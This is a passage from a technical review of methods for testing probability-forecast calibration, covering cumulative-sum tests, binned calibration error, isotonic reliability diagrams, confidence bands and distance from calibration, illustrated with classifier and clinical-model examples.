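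For 1,000 cases with scores near 0.8, σ = √(1,000 × 0.16)/1,000 = 0.0126. The table compares the two metrics with the binned calibration error for the same cases.

| Metric | Average under perfect calibration | 95% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum absolute value | 0.016 | 0.028 |
| Range | 0.020 | 0.032 |
| Binned calibration error, 15 bins | 0.039 | 0.052 |

The largest gap between a perfect forecaster's running count of events and its expected value averages about 16, and exceeds 28 only 5% of the time. With 10,000 cases, the average largest gap falls to 0.005 as a fraction of the number of cases.

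A metric with a low floor can still respond weakly to real errors, so a lower floor alone isn't an advantage. But the cumulative metrics keep the direction of each gap, which helps when the errors are consistently in the same direction. If the 1,000 scores are near 0.82 and the true frequency is 0.80, the maximum absolute value exceeds its threshold about 36% of the time, compared with 20% for the 15-bin error and 38% for a two-sided test of the total count.

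The Brownian approximation is conservative. Tygert generated 100,000 perfectly calibrated datasets at each of three sizes (100, 1,000 and 10,000 cases) and for three ways of spacing the scores. The p-values were somewhat too large, most of all with 100 cases, because the real path has only n points and misses some of the peaks a continuous path would reach.

### Bins that narrow as data arrive

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues proved a theorem about what happens to binned error when an analyst uses new data to make the bins narrower rather than fuller. They weight each bin by its width on the score scale, not by its number of cases. For a perfect forecaster, the squared gap in a bin with ν cases near score s averages s(1 − s)/ν. As the bins narrow, the weighted sum over them approaches an integral,

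∫ s(1 − s)/ν(s) ds

from 0 to 1, where ν(s) is the number of cases in the bin that contains s. If ν stays below some fixed limit over even a short interval of scores, the integral stays above a fixed positive number, however many cases there are in total.

Suppose every bin always holds 16 cases, so that doubling the data doubles the number of bins. The integral of s(1 − s) from 0 to 1 is 1/6, so the squared error averages about 1/96, or 0.010, and the square root of that average is 0.10, however much data there is. The average absolute gap doesn't shrink to zero either, because a number between 0 and 1 is at least as large as its square. Here it doesn't fall below about 0.08.

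For a perfect forecaster, the cumulative metrics go to zero as n grows, because σ is at most 1/(2√n). They add the signed differences between outcomes and forecasts, so positive and negative noise can cancel. Binned error takes the absolute value in each small bin before adding, so noise in one bin can't cancel noise in another.

If the forecaster is miscalibrated, the cumulative metrics do not go to zero. As data accumulate, the maximum absolute value approaches the largest absolute value of the running total of c(s) − s, weighted by how often the forecaster uses each score. Wherever the calibration curve differs from the diagonal, this running total rises or falls, so it can't stay at zero. With enough cases, the test will therefore detect any fixed miscalibration, but not one that oscillates faster and faster as the data grow.

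The theorem is less damaging to binning than Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues suggest. They conclude that binned errors need "infinitely denser" observations and call them "largely unusable", but the floor persists only if the number of cases in each bin stays small. With a fixed 15 bins, the floor shrinks as the data grow, although errors that cancel inside a bin remain hidden. With √n bins, both the number of bins and the number of cases in each can increase, so both problems shrink as the data grow. The theorem doesn't show how well a sensible choice of bins performs with 1,000 cases.

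### Experiments with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 cases

Tygert's experiments used three artificial forecasters with known calibration curves. The first has evenly spaced scores and an error that changes linearly with the score. The second has more low scores than high ones and errs in one direction, mostly around a score of 0.25, but is perfectly calibrated in a narrow notch at that score. The third has more high scores than low ones, and its error oscillates. The table gives the range for one simulated dataset of each size, with the number of standard deviations σ in brackets. The last row is for a perfectly calibrated forecaster.

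| Forecaster | 100 cases | 1,000 cases | 10,000 cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear error | 0.139 (3.4) | 0.120 (9.3) | 0.103 (25.3) |
| Error in one direction | 0.189 (5.2) | 0.191 (16.5) | 0.178 (48.8) |
| Oscillating error | 0.148 (3.6) | 0.145 (11.2) | 0.148 (36.1) |
| No error | 0.035 (1.0) | 0.019 (1.6) | 0.004 (1.2) |

As the sample grows, the miscalibrated forecasters' ranges stay roughly the same, but the number of standard deviations they span increases greatly. All three forecasters exceed the 2.50 threshold even with 100 cases, though their errors are very large. The second forecaster's errors all have the same sign, so a range of 0.18 means an average error of about 18 percentage points.

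With the oscillating error and 100 cases, the maximum absolute value was 2.7σ (p = 0.013), while the range gave p = 0.001. The range did better because the path went well above and well below zero. When the errors all have the same sign, the two metrics are nearly equal, and the maximum absolute value has the lower threshold for significance.

The plots differed less than the metrics might suggest. Tygert judged that reliability diagrams also worked well for the linear error with 1,000 or 10,000 cases. With 100 cases they became hard to read, while the cumulative plot still had roughly the right slopes for scores below 0.2 and above 0.8. Between those scores, it showed that there were too few data to tell. For this forecaster, Tygert found the cumulative plots more informative, "but only mildly".

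Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues used similar forecasters to illustrate their theorem. They put 16 cases in each bin at every sample size and averaged the results over nine datasets. The binned errors were almost the same for calibrated and miscalibrated forecasters, and more data did not help tell them apart. As the sample grew, the cumulative metrics fell quickly towards zero for the calibrated forecasters and stayed level for the miscalibrated ones. Using 16 cases per bin favours their argument, since few analysts with 30,000 cases would use 2,000 bins.

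The paper also tested an 18-layer ResNet on the 1,281,167 training photographs of ImageNet. Both cumulative metrics were 0.033, or 112σ, so the miscalibration was beyond doubt but modest. The cumulative plot was flat at scores of 0.97 and above, so about a third of the photographs had well-calibrated scores. On this huge dataset, the binned errors were fairly stable between 8 and 1,024 bins, and the paper accepts that they might be decent metrics there. For single classes of about 1,300 photographs, the binned errors changed enormously with the number of bins.

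### Separating overall bias from the rest

The end of the path, C_n, shows only whether the forecaster expected the right total number of events. Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2024), in *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*, test this total separately from the shape of the path. They plot

S = Σ(y − s)/√T against t = Σ s(1 − s)/T

where both sums in the numerators run over the cases so far, and T is the sum of s(1 − s) over all cases. Under perfect calibration, the variance of S at time t is exactly t, as for Brownian motion.

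The final value, S_n, is approximately standard normal, which gives a p-value p_A for the total. Subtracting the straight line from the start of the path to its end leaves S − tS_n. For Brownian motion, this is a *Brownian bridge*, a random path that starts and ends at zero. The bridge is independent of the final value because their covariance at each time t is t − t × 1 = 0, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent.

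The largest absolute value of the bridge, B, therefore gives a second, independent p-value,

p_B = 2(exp(−2B²) − exp(−8B²) + exp(−18B²) − …)

which falls below 0.05 when B exceeds about 1.36. This is the usual Kolmogorov–Smirnov distribution, so most statistical software can calculate it. Fisher's method then combines the two p-values. If q = p_A × p_B, the combined p-value is q(1 − ln q).

Neither part is enough alone. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the total. The bridge can't detect an error proportional to s(1 − s), because subtracting the line removes it completely, but such an error has the same sign at every score and so shifts the total. With enough data, only a calibrated forecaster can pass both parts.

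The calculation below applies this method to the 200 forecasts used to compare the older tests. These forecasts have 20 cases at each of ten scores, so the running sum is taken only after all the cases at each score. Having so few distinct scores makes the p-values somewhat too high.

| Test | Scores too extreme | Scores too low | Alternating gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum absolute value | 1.55σ (p = 0.24) | 3.11σ (p = 0.004) | 0.52σ (p = 0.99) |
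| Range | 1.55σ (p = 0.46) | 3.11σ (p = 0.007) | 1.04σ (p = 0.92) |
| Bridge test, combined | p = 0.08 | p = 0.01 | p = 1.00 |

When the scores are too extreme, the observed total equals the expected total, so p_A = 1. The path rises to 9 extra events and then returns to zero. A free random walk could easily rise that far, but a walk that has to end at zero rarely does, so p_B = 0.016. Combining p_B with the uninformative p_A raises the result to 0.08. When the scores are too low, nearly all the evidence is in the total, and including p_B weakens it.

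Sadatsafavi and Petkau found the same pattern in two sets of simulations. In the first set, the miscalibration was a straight line in log-odds. Each simulated sample had 100, 250 or 1,000 cases, and each setting had 2,500 samples. The likelihood-ratio version of Cox's test was the most powerful, as theory predicts. The bridge test was usually next, ahead of the maximum absolute value and the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, except when the slope was right and only the intercept was wrong. In the second set, the miscalibration was curved, and Cox's test could have low power. The bridge test was again more powerful than the maximum absolute value in almost every setting where the slope was wrong.

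For perfectly calibrated forecasts, both cumulative tests rejected calibration slightly too rarely in small samples. A suggested rough rule is that Σ s(1 − s) should be at least 30, which takes about 190 cases with scores near 0.8. Below that, an analyst can simulate outcomes from the scores instead of relying on an approximation.

They also applied the test to two models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, using 23,034 American patients from a clinical trial. One model was built from 17,796 patients in other countries, and the other from 500 of those patients. The combined p-value was 0.27 for the first model. For the second, the predicted number of deaths was close to the actual number (p_A = 0.49), but B was 3.34 and the combined p-value was below 0.001. A test using only the maximum absolute value gave weaker evidence that the second model was miscalibrated (p = 0.01).

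If an analyst fits a logistic regression by maximum likelihood and tests it on the same cases, S_n is always zero. In that case, Sadatsafavi and Petkau suggest using only the bridge part. Fitting also affects the shape of the path, so the p-value is only approximate. *Nonparametric Assessment of the Calibration of Individualized Treatment Effects* extends the cumulative approach to predictions of how much a treatment will help each patient.

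### Reading the metrics as sizes of error

With unlimited data, neither cumulative metric can exceed the true calibration error, the average of |c(s) − s|. They equal it only when all the errors have the same sign. Otherwise, positive and negative errors partly cancel in the running sum, as the alternating gaps in the table do. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test rejected calibration for those outcomes with p = 0.03, but none of the three cumulative tests came close to rejecting it.

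The forecaster whose errors alternate between 5 points too high and 5 points too low over ten equal bands of scores has a true error of 0.05. Each band moves the path by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, and the next band moves it back, so the range with unlimited data is only 0.005. With an outcome variance of 0.16, the 95% threshold falls to 0.005 only at about 40,000 cases. Ten bins that happened to match the bands would usually detect the error with 1,000 cases. In general, if the errors form m stretches of constant sign, the range is at least 1/m of the true error. The range is therefore a good guide to the size of simple miscalibration, but a poor one when the curve crosses the diagonal many times.

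A serious error that affects few cases also barely changes the metrics. The smaller heart-attack model overestimated risk by an average of 8.6 percentage points among patients with a predicted risk above 23%, but the maximum absolute value was only 0.0042 because those patients were about 6% of the total. The true calibration error would be small for the same reason, but a doctor treating high-risk patients would want to know about the overestimate. Tygert also compared ImageNet photographs of sunglasses with all the photographs that had similar scores. The plot showed an obvious, steep drop at the highest scores, which had almost no effect on either metric.

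Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, interpret the range as a universal measure of effect size between 0 and 1: the largest total miscalibration over any interval of scores. They calculate it for the whole population and many subpopulations, multiply each result by the ratio of the whole population's σ to the subpopulation's σ, and take the maximum. A subpopulation with 1% of the cases and a similar distribution of scores has a σ ten times larger, so its range is divided by ten. Without this adjustment, the metric was mostly noise in their experiments. The adjustment doesn't remove the problem of multiple comparisons. With many subpopulations, the largest adjusted range will often exceed 2.50σ by chance, so the threshold for a single range no longer applies.

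### Ties and dependent outcomes

Sorting by score does not determine the order of cases with the same score. Suppose 100 cases have a score of 0.8 and exactly 80 events happen. If the analyst lists the events first, the running difference between actual and expected events rises to 80 × 0.2 = 16 before returning to zero. That is four standard deviations, which seems to be strong evidence against the forecaster even though the forecast total was exactly right. Software that sorts by score and then by outcome would produce this mistake.

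Tygert handles ties either by ordering the tied cases at random, which makes the result vary a little from run to run, or by merging them into one case with their average outcome and a correspondingly larger weight. In a similar comparison of 679 households in one Californian county with the state as a whole, random ordering gave p = 0.10 for the range and merging gave p = 0.14. If a forecaster uses only a few distinct scores, merging leaves a path with only a few steps, so simulation is safer than the Brownian formulas.

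The formula for σ also requires the gaps to be uncorrelated, and Tygert's p-values assume independent outcomes. Suppose cases come in groups of five, and all five cases in a group always have the same score and the same outcome. The true standard deviation is then √5 times σ, and in a large sample a perfectly calibrated forecaster's maximum absolute value would exceed 2.24σ about 63% of the time.

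Bröcker (2020), in *Uniform reliability tests for forecasting systems with small lead time*, proved that the Brownian limit for the maximum absolute value can hold without independence when forecasts are made in sequence. This is difficult to prove because the path follows the order of the scores, while a forecaster learns from outcomes in order of time. Bröcker first fixes a score threshold and sums y − s, in order of time, over all forecasts with scores up to that threshold. This sum is a martingale with weights of 0 and 1, like those in the 1993 test. The harder part of the proof shows that the approximation holds at all thresholds at once.

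The proof assumes that the process generating forecasts and outcomes doesn't change over time, that the scores vary continuously, and that each outcome is known before the next forecast. As in the 1993 test, the null hypothesis is stricter than c(s) = s. Bröcker expects a similar test for forecasts several days ahead to need further assumptions about how quickly the dependence between outcomes fades.

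## What must be assumed about the calibration curve, from 2021

Cumulative sums avoid the choice of bins, but they can miss errors that change sign many times. Every other test has a similar weakness when a forecaster's scores never repeat. To conclude from such scores that a forecaster is well calibrated, we have to assume something about the shape of the calibration curve.

### Errors that no test can find

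Suppose a forecaster gives every case a different score between 0.1 and 0.9, and every score is wrong by 10 percentage points. A fair coin, tossed separately for each case, decides whether the true probability is s + 0.1 or s − 0.1. Averaged over the toss, the probability of the event is

½(s + 0.1) + ½(s − 0.1) = s

which is the same as under perfect calibration. The tosses are independent, so the outcomes are too. For example, two events with scores of 0.6 and 0.7 would both happen with probability 0.42 if the scores were right. The four possible pairs of tosses give probabilities of 0.56, 0.42, 0.40 and 0.30, which also average 0.42.

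The outcomes therefore have the same distribution as a perfect forecaster's, whatever the sample size. A test that rejects perfect forecasters 5% of the time will also reject this forecaster 5% of the time, averaged over the tosses. So for at least one pattern of tosses, the test's power is 5% or less, even though the calibration error is 0.10 for every pattern.

The argument fails when scores repeat. If two cases have a score of 0.5 and a single coin toss sets the event probability for both to either 0.6 or 0.4, both events happen with probability ½(0.36 + 0.16) = 0.26 instead of 0.25. The extra 0.01 is the squared error, which the meteorologists' bias correction detects by comparing pairs of cases in the same group.

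Similar reasoning limits what we can learn about a single case. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) proves that a confidence interval for a case's true probability can't keep shrinking as data accumulate if it has to be valid for any distribution of the data. Suppose every case has a true probability of 0.5 and no two cases are alike. The data would look the same if coin tosses had settled every outcome in advance, which would make each true probability 0 or 1. A 95% interval must be valid in that situation too, and it can't depend on the toss for a new case, so it must include both 0 and 1 at least 90% of the time.

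Random signs make the calibration curve jump between neighbouring scores. Lee and colleagues proved with sine waves that requiring a continuous curve doesn't help. In their construction, the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and between 0.25 and 0.75 the curve is

c(s) = s + √(s(1 − s)/3) × sin(2πi(s − 1/4))

where i is a whole number that sets how fast the wave oscillates. The average error is about 0.09 for every i. If we choose i at random from 1 to M, the average power of a 5% test on n cases is at most

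0.05 + √(((13/12)ⁿ − 1)/M)

With 100 cases and M = 30 million waves, the second term is 0.01, so there is at least one wave that the test misses 94% of the time. With more cases, M has to be larger, but there is always an M that is large enough.

Cumulative tests still eventually detect any fixed miscalibration, as shown earlier, but they need more cases the faster the error oscillates, so no sample size is enough for every error. A test based on the range of the cumulative sum needs about 40,000 cases to detect a 5-point error that changes sign from each of ten score bands to the next, and about 4 million if there are 100 bands. An analyst who finds no miscalibration in a fixed test set therefore can't tell whether the forecaster is calibrated or the error oscillates too fast to detect with that many cases.

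Rejecting perfect calibration requires no assumption about the curve, because under the null hypothesis the curve is the diagonal, which is both smooth and rising. Assuming that the curve is smooth or rising matters when an analyst wants to know how large an undetected error could be.

### Smooth curves

One remedy is to assume that the error c(s) − s changes gradually. The error is *Lipschitz* if, between any two scores, it changes by at most a constant L times the distance between them. If L is 1, the errors at scores of 0.70 and 0.72 differ by at most 2 percentage points. *Hölder smoothness* generalises this by raising the distance to a power h. With L = 1 and h = 1/2, the same two errors could differ by up to √0.02, or about 14 points. For h between 1 and 2, the condition applies to the slope of the error instead, with power h − 1, so the curve has no corners.

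Lee and colleagues' test, T-Cal, divides the scale into B bins of equal width. In the notation used for ECE, its statistic for yes-or-no outcomes is

T = Σ(n_b/n)[(f_b − s_b)² − Σ(y − s)²/n_b²]

where the inner sum runs over the cases in bin b. Under perfect calibration, the squared gap and the term subtracted from it have the same average, so T averages zero. This is true even if the scores in a bin differ. A bin with one case contributes nothing.

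Without the subtraction, the statistic can be lower on average for a miscalibrated forecaster than for a perfectly calibrated one. Lee and colleagues show this with a simulation of 10,000 cases from an underconfident forecaster with a rough calibration curve, using about 4,300 bins. The forecaster's scores were too close to 50%, so the outcomes were less noisy than the scores implied. This lowered the statistic by more than the miscalibration raised it.

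The paper proves that a simple formula for the rejection threshold keeps false alarms below 5%, but the resulting threshold is much higher than necessary, by a factor of more than ten when scores are evenly spread and there are many bins. The paper recommends consistency resampling instead, with the 95th percentile of T as the threshold.

The best number of bins depends on the smoothness. Under perfect calibration, the standard deviation of T is roughly proportional to √B/n, so the squared error has to be larger than that to stand out. An error can cancel inside a bin of width 1/B only if it is no larger than about (1/B)^h. Setting the two limits equal gives B = n^(2/(4h + 1)) and a smallest detectable error proportional to

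n^(−2h/(4h + 1))

For a Lipschitz error, this means about 16 bins for 1,000 cases and 40 for 10,000. The paper proves that no test can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. The proof uses a smooth version of the coin tosses, in which the curve has a small bump, randomly up or down, in each bin.

| Error | 1,000 cases | 10,000 cases | Increase in cases needed to halve it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
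| Rough (h = 1/2) | 0.100 | 0.046 | 8.0 times |
| Lipschitz (h = 1) | 0.063 | 0.025 | 5.7 times |
| Smoother (h = 2) | 0.046 | 0.017 | 4.8 times |
| Known shape, as in Cox's test | 0.032 | 0.010 | 4.0 times |

The middle columns leave out the constant, so they show how fast the smallest detectable error shrinks as cases are added, but not its actual size. It shrinks much more slowly when a test covers all the probabilities that a classifier gives to several classes. With ten classes and a Lipschitz error, halving the smallest detectable error takes about 90 times as many cases.

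Analysts rarely know how smooth the error is, so another version of T-Cal tries 2, 4, 8 and more bins and rejects calibration if any of the results is significant. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, it tests each bin width at a threshold of 5% divided by the number of widths. The 200 forecasts whose scores are too extreme show why the search helps. With ten bins, T is −0.002, which is no evidence of miscalibration. With two bins, it is 0.006 and the p-value is about 0.01, because the gaps in each half of the scale nearly all have the same sign. But in a search over five widths, a p-value has to be below 0.01 to be significant, so this result would be borderline.

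In simulations with an oscillating calibration curve, T-Cal missed the error much less often than Cox's test or a resampling test of the ordinary ECE, and only T-Cal improved with more data. The design favoured T-Cal, because neither Cox's test nor a test with a fixed number of wide bins can detect rapid oscillations. T-Cal also used the right number of bins for the smoothness of the curve, which an analyst wouldn't know. A comparison with equal numbers of bins is more informative about the statistic itself, and in that comparison the statistic T did better than uncorrected squared gaps, which did better than absolute gaps.

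Lee and colleagues then tested nine image classifiers, three on each of three datasets, using the probability of the top class as the score. The table shows how many of the three networks on each dataset passed, meaning the test did not reject perfect calibration.

| Recalibration method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Platt scaling | 0 | 3 | 0 |
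| Polynomial scaling | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Isotonic regression | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Histogram binning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scaling, then binning | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A network can pass the test with a larger error than one that fails. An ImageNet network with an ECE of 0.46% failed, while a CIFAR-100 network with 1.84% passed. After recalibration, the test sets had 40,000 images for ImageNet and 8,000 for each CIFAR dataset. With 8,000 cases and 15 bins, noise alone can produce an average ECE of up to about 1.7%. The same CIFAR-100 network failed after scaling and binning, with an ECE of 1.57%. The researchers used a binomial test for the two binning methods because these output only a few distinct scores, so the rows of the table are not strictly comparable.

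T-Cal's power guarantee doesn't strictly cover these networks either. It assumes that scores occur throughout the scale, but with ten classes the top class never has a probability below 0.1.

### Rising curves

The other common assumption is that events with higher scores happen at least as often as events with lower scores. This also limits how fast the error can oscillate. If c(s) is 0.05 above the diagonal at one score, it can't be 0.05 below the diagonal until the score has risen by at least 0.10. In general, the error can't fall by more than the score rises, which is a one-sided Lipschitz condition with L = 1. The error can still jump upwards.

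*Isotonic regression* finds the non-falling curve with the smallest squared distance to the outcomes. The usual algorithm is *pooling adjacent violators*:

1. Sort the cases by score and put each one in its own block.
2. If a block has a higher mean outcome than the next block up, merge the two and take the mean of all their cases.
3. Repeat until the means never fall.

Suppose eight cases, sorted by score, have outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1. Isotonic regression merges the second, third and fourth cases into a block with a mean of 1/3, and the next three into a block with a mean of 2/3. The fitted curve therefore has four steps, at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) describes the method as adaptive binning, in which the data determine the bin boundaries. It also shows that the fitted values have zero calibration error on the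 data used to fit them. This is always true because each value is the mean outcome of its block, so an analyst has to check the fitted values on new data.

In the 2020 paper with the rain forecasts for Niamey, Dimitriadis and colleagues proposed plotting this fitted curve as the reliability diagram. Nobody has to choose a number of bins, so two analysts with the same data get the same diagram. For one set of forecasts, based on 52 runs of a weather model, the curve is flat at 0.125 for scores from 9/52 to 20/52 and at 0.481 for scores from 21/52 to 42/52.

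The paper also measures miscalibration as the original Brier score minus the Brier score of the fitted values. The weather model has a miscalibration of 0.066 and a Brier score of 0.266. A purely statistical forecast did better on both, with 0.017 and 0.206. The measure can never be negative, which the paper presents as an advantage over some earlier decompositions. But this also means that sampling noise makes it positive on average, even for a perfectly calibrated forecast.

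Isotonic regression treats any fall in the observed frequencies as noise and merges the blocks where it occurs. For the 200 forecasts whose scores are too low, the observed frequencies always rise, so the isotonic measure equals Murphy's reliability term, 0.0085. For the outcomes with alternating gaps, the reliability term is 0.0180 but the isotonic measure is 0.0119. Merging blocks removes much of the noise if the true curve rises, but if the curve doesn't rise, it removes much of the real error.

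If the scores vary continuously, the error of the fitted isotonic curve at a given score shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many cases. A binned diagram can match this rate if the number of bins grows as n^(1/3). In the 2020 simulations, the isotonic curve was still more accurate than every binned alternative at every sample size. But all of those simulations used perfectly calibrated forecasts, so the true curve was always a smooth, rising line.

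The number of steps in the curve is also limited, because each step has a different mean and a block of k cases can only have a mean of 0/k, 1/k and so on up to k/k. Ten cases allow at most five steps: 0 and 1 from one case each, 1/2 from two cases, and 1/3 and 2/3 from three cases each. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (Rossellini, Barber and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact maximum for any number of cases, which is about 0.88 × n^(2/3) in large samples, or roughly 88 steps for 1,000 cases and 410 for 10,000. The paper uses this limit to bound the calibration error of scores recalibrated by isotonic regression, without assuming anything about the calibration curve.

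This guarantee doesn't require a rising curve. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) makes the same point and describes a rising curve as a heuristic that motivates the method. Recalibration gives every case in a block the same new score, so errors within the block can average out. But the new scores may no longer separate cases with different probabilities, so *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, calls the results sub-optimal when the true curve falls. Measuring the error of the original scores does require assuming that the curve rises.

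### Confidence bands for the whole curve

The consistency and confidence bands in the 2020 paper apply to one score at a time, and the confidence bands rely on resampling. In 2022, Dimitriadis and colleagues cited proofs that resampling can fail for isotonic regression even in large samples. They proposed a band that contains the whole calibration curve with at least 95% probability, for any number of cases. They assumed only that the outcomes are independent and that the curve never falls.

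The method considers every run of consecutive scores. If the curve rises, every case in a run has at least the true frequency at the run's lowest score, so the number of events tends to be at least as high as if all the cases had that frequency. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound calculated from the run is therefore valid for the curve at that score and at all lower scores. Similarly, the lower bound is valid at the run's highest score and at all higher scores. At each score, the band uses the tightest upper and lower bounds from the runs that apply.

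With N distinct scores there are N² + N bounds, so each can have an error probability of at most 0.05/(N² + N). For 1,000 scores this is about 1 in 20 million, and each bound must be about 5.3 standard deviations from the observed frequency. A longer run has less noise, but its average frequency is further from the frequency at its end. For 1,000 cases with evenly spread and perfectly calibrated scores, a normal approximation implies that the run length that best balances these effects gives a band extending about 29 percentage points on either side near a score of 50%. If the analyst considers only runs that start and end at multiples of 0.001, this falls to about 13 points with 10,000 cases and 3 points with a million. The band is narrower near 0 and 1, where the outcomes are less noisy.

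Dimitriadis and colleagues say that their bands need at least 5,000 cases to be useful. In their simulations with rising curves, the bands contained the true frequency at more than 99.8% of scores, so they are wider than necessary. Bands based on the polynomial method of Nattino and colleagues rarely had the right coverage unless the curve had the shape the method assumes.

Their main example predicts whether a baby will weigh less than 2,500 grams, using American births from 2017. The researchers fitted three models and tested them on a million births they had set aside. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test rejected all three, with p-values of essentially zero. But the band for the first model contained the diagonal at every predicted risk, and at a predicted risk of 5% the band for the true frequency ran from 4.6% to 6.7%. The third model used a different link function (the formula that turns a weighted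 sum of the predictors into a probability), and its band excluded the diagonal for some predicted risks below 10%, which are the most common.

The band is evidence that the first model is nearly calibrated, which a high p-value could never be. We can set a tolerance, such as 2 percentage points, and test the null hypothesis that the error is larger. At a predicted risk of 5%, the band lies entirely between 3% and 7%, so we can reject this hypothesis there. We could not reject it with a tolerance of 1 point. With too few cases, the band would be too wide to support a claim of near-calibration. Because the band covers all scores at once, the reader can also choose the tolerance after seeing the band.

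A 2-point tolerance may be too generous for rare events. If the true frequency is 6.7%, a prediction of 5% is within the tolerance but understates the risk by a quarter.

*Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (Delong, Gatti and Wüthrich, 2025) extends the method to other kinds of outcome, such as the number or size of insurance claims. For yes-or-no outcomes, its bands are the same as the 2022 ones. In the paper's formal version of the reversed test, the null hypothesis is that the error exceeds the tolerance at practically every score, so rejecting it shows only that the model is nearly calibrated at some scores. We can claim that the model is nearly calibrated over the whole scale only if the band stays within the tolerance at every score.

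They also measured how often the band detects miscalibration, using 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 positive amounts each. The forecasts took six values from 10 to 15. When the forecasts were right, the band rejected calibration in 5 datasets, where a 5% test could have rejected it in 50. When every outcome was 0.5 too high, the band rejected calibration in 291. That is very low power for a shift of nearly eight standard errors of the average outcome, which a simple test of the total would almost never miss. In proportion to the noise, the shift is comparable to an error of 12 percentage points for forecasts near 50%.

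Merging all the cases with the same forecast reduced the number of runs from 500,500 to 21, and the band then detected the shift in 995 datasets. Merging identical forecasts loses no information, and the 2022 method already treats tied scores as one. Merging scores that are only close together assumes that their true frequencies are close too. Delong and colleagues describe the bands as generally wide and the tests as having low power.

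### When the curve is jagged or falls

Lee and colleagues give a rough argument that a neural network's calibration curve could be smooth. The argument assumes that the network's output changes smoothly with its input, each image has only one correct label, and the boundaries between classes are reasonably regular. They consider the last assumption essentially impossible to verify. They expect smoothness to fail badly for models with obvious jumps, such as decision trees trained on discrete features.

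For example, a medical model might use only age group, sex, smoking and a few diagnoses. Patients with scores of 0.301 and 0.302 could then have entirely different combinations of these features, so there is no reason to expect similar errors in their scores. The true frequency could even be lower at 0.302 than at 0.301, so assuming a rising curve wouldn't help. If there are only a few combinations, each score will repeat often enough for us to check it separately. Calibration is harder to check when there are many combinations and few cases of each.

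Gneiting and Resin note that a falling curve produces flat stretches in an isotonic reliability diagram, although noise and a truly flat curve do so too. The 2022 bands provide a formal test of the assumption that the curve rises. If the curve falls far enough, the lower bound from one run of scores will be above the upper bound from a run of higher scores, and the assumption is rejected.

This happened with the second birth-weight model, for predicted risks between 0.1% and 2.7%. It differed from the first model in treating the week of gestation as a continuous number instead of dividing it into four categories. The crossing is itself evidence of miscalibration, because a calibrated model's curve can't fall.

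With a million births, the test can detect quite small falls. Dimitriadis and colleagues also tried it on smaller samples from a wave-shaped curve. The table shows how often the test detected a fall, for four sizes of drop from peak to trough.

| Drop | 1,024 cases | 4,096 cases | 8,192 cases | 32,768 cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 points | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 points | 0% | 0% | 1% | 89% |
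| 14 points | 0% | 8% | 71% | 100% |
| 27 points | 14% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With about 1,000 cases, the test misses a 27-point drop 86% of the time. An analyst who applies these bands to a test set of that size has to use knowledge of the model to justify assuming that the curve rises, because the data can't confirm it.

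## New definitions of calibration error that tolerate sampling noise, from 2023

If no test can find every error in the calibration curve, one response is to measure something other than the average of |c(s) − s|. In *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022, published at a conference in 2023), Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues argue that this definition is part of the problem. They propose measuring how far a forecaster is from the nearest perfectly calibrated one. A version of this distance can be estimated from a finite sample without any assumption about the curve.

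### A small change in the scores, a large change in the error

Suppose it rains on half of all days and a forecaster says 50% every day. The true calibration error is 0. Now suppose the forecaster instead says 49% on every dry day and 51% on every rainy day. Each forecast has moved by only 1 percentage point, but the error is now 0.49, because it never rains after a forecast of 49% and always rains after a forecast of 51%. If the forecasts had moved by only 0.1 percentage points, the error would be 0.499. The true calibration error is therefore *discontinuous*, meaning that an arbitrarily small change in the forecasts can change it by a large amount.

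Binning doesn't fix this. With 15 equal-width bins, 49% and 51% fall in the same bin and the binned error is 0. With 16 bins, a boundary at 50% separates them and the error is 0.49. The maximum of the cumulative sum also jumps, from 0 to 0.245.

The jumps help explain why nobody can estimate the true error without assumptions. In the random-sign argument, a forecaster who is wrong by 10 points at every score produces the same outcomes as a perfect one. If that forecaster changed the scores very slightly, so that many neighbouring cases shared a score, the random errors would nearly cancel. So two forecasters with almost the same scores and the same outcomes can have errors of 0.10 and almost 0, and we can't tell from a sample which one we have.

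Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues (2024), in *How Flawed Is ECE?*, worked out where the jumps occur. The true error is continuous at a forecaster only if the error equals the average distance between each case's score and its true probability. A perfectly calibrated forecaster meets this condition only if it gives every case its true probability, so all other calibrated forecasters, including the one that always gives 50%, are at a jump. A tiny change in the scores can make the error much larger, but not much smaller.

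### Distance from calibration

Błasiok and colleagues define the *distance from calibration* as the smallest average change to the scores that would make the forecaster perfectly calibrated. If s is the score of a case and g is its new score, the distance is the minimum of

E|s − g|

over all perfectly calibrated ways of choosing g. For the forecaster who says 49% and 51%, changing every forecast to 50% costs 0.01, so the distance is at most 0.01. The distance is never larger than the true calibration error, because replacing every score s with c(s) is one way to calibrate a forecaster.

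Unlike every measure discussed so far, this distance can depend on facts about the cases beyond their scores and outcomes. Suppose half the scores are 45% and half are 55%, and the event happens half the time at each score. The true calibration error is 0.05. If every outcome is a fair coin toss, the only calibrated forecast is 50% for every case, so the distance is also 0.05.

But suppose known facts about each case settle its outcome in advance. We could then choose events that make up 2.5% of all cases and raise their scores from 45% to 55%, and lower the scores of equally many non-events from 55% to 45%. Events would now make up exactly 45% of the cases scored 45% and 55% of those scored 55%. This changes 5% of the scores by 0.10 each, so the distance is at most 0.005. The scores and outcomes look the same in both situations, although one distance is at least ten times the other.

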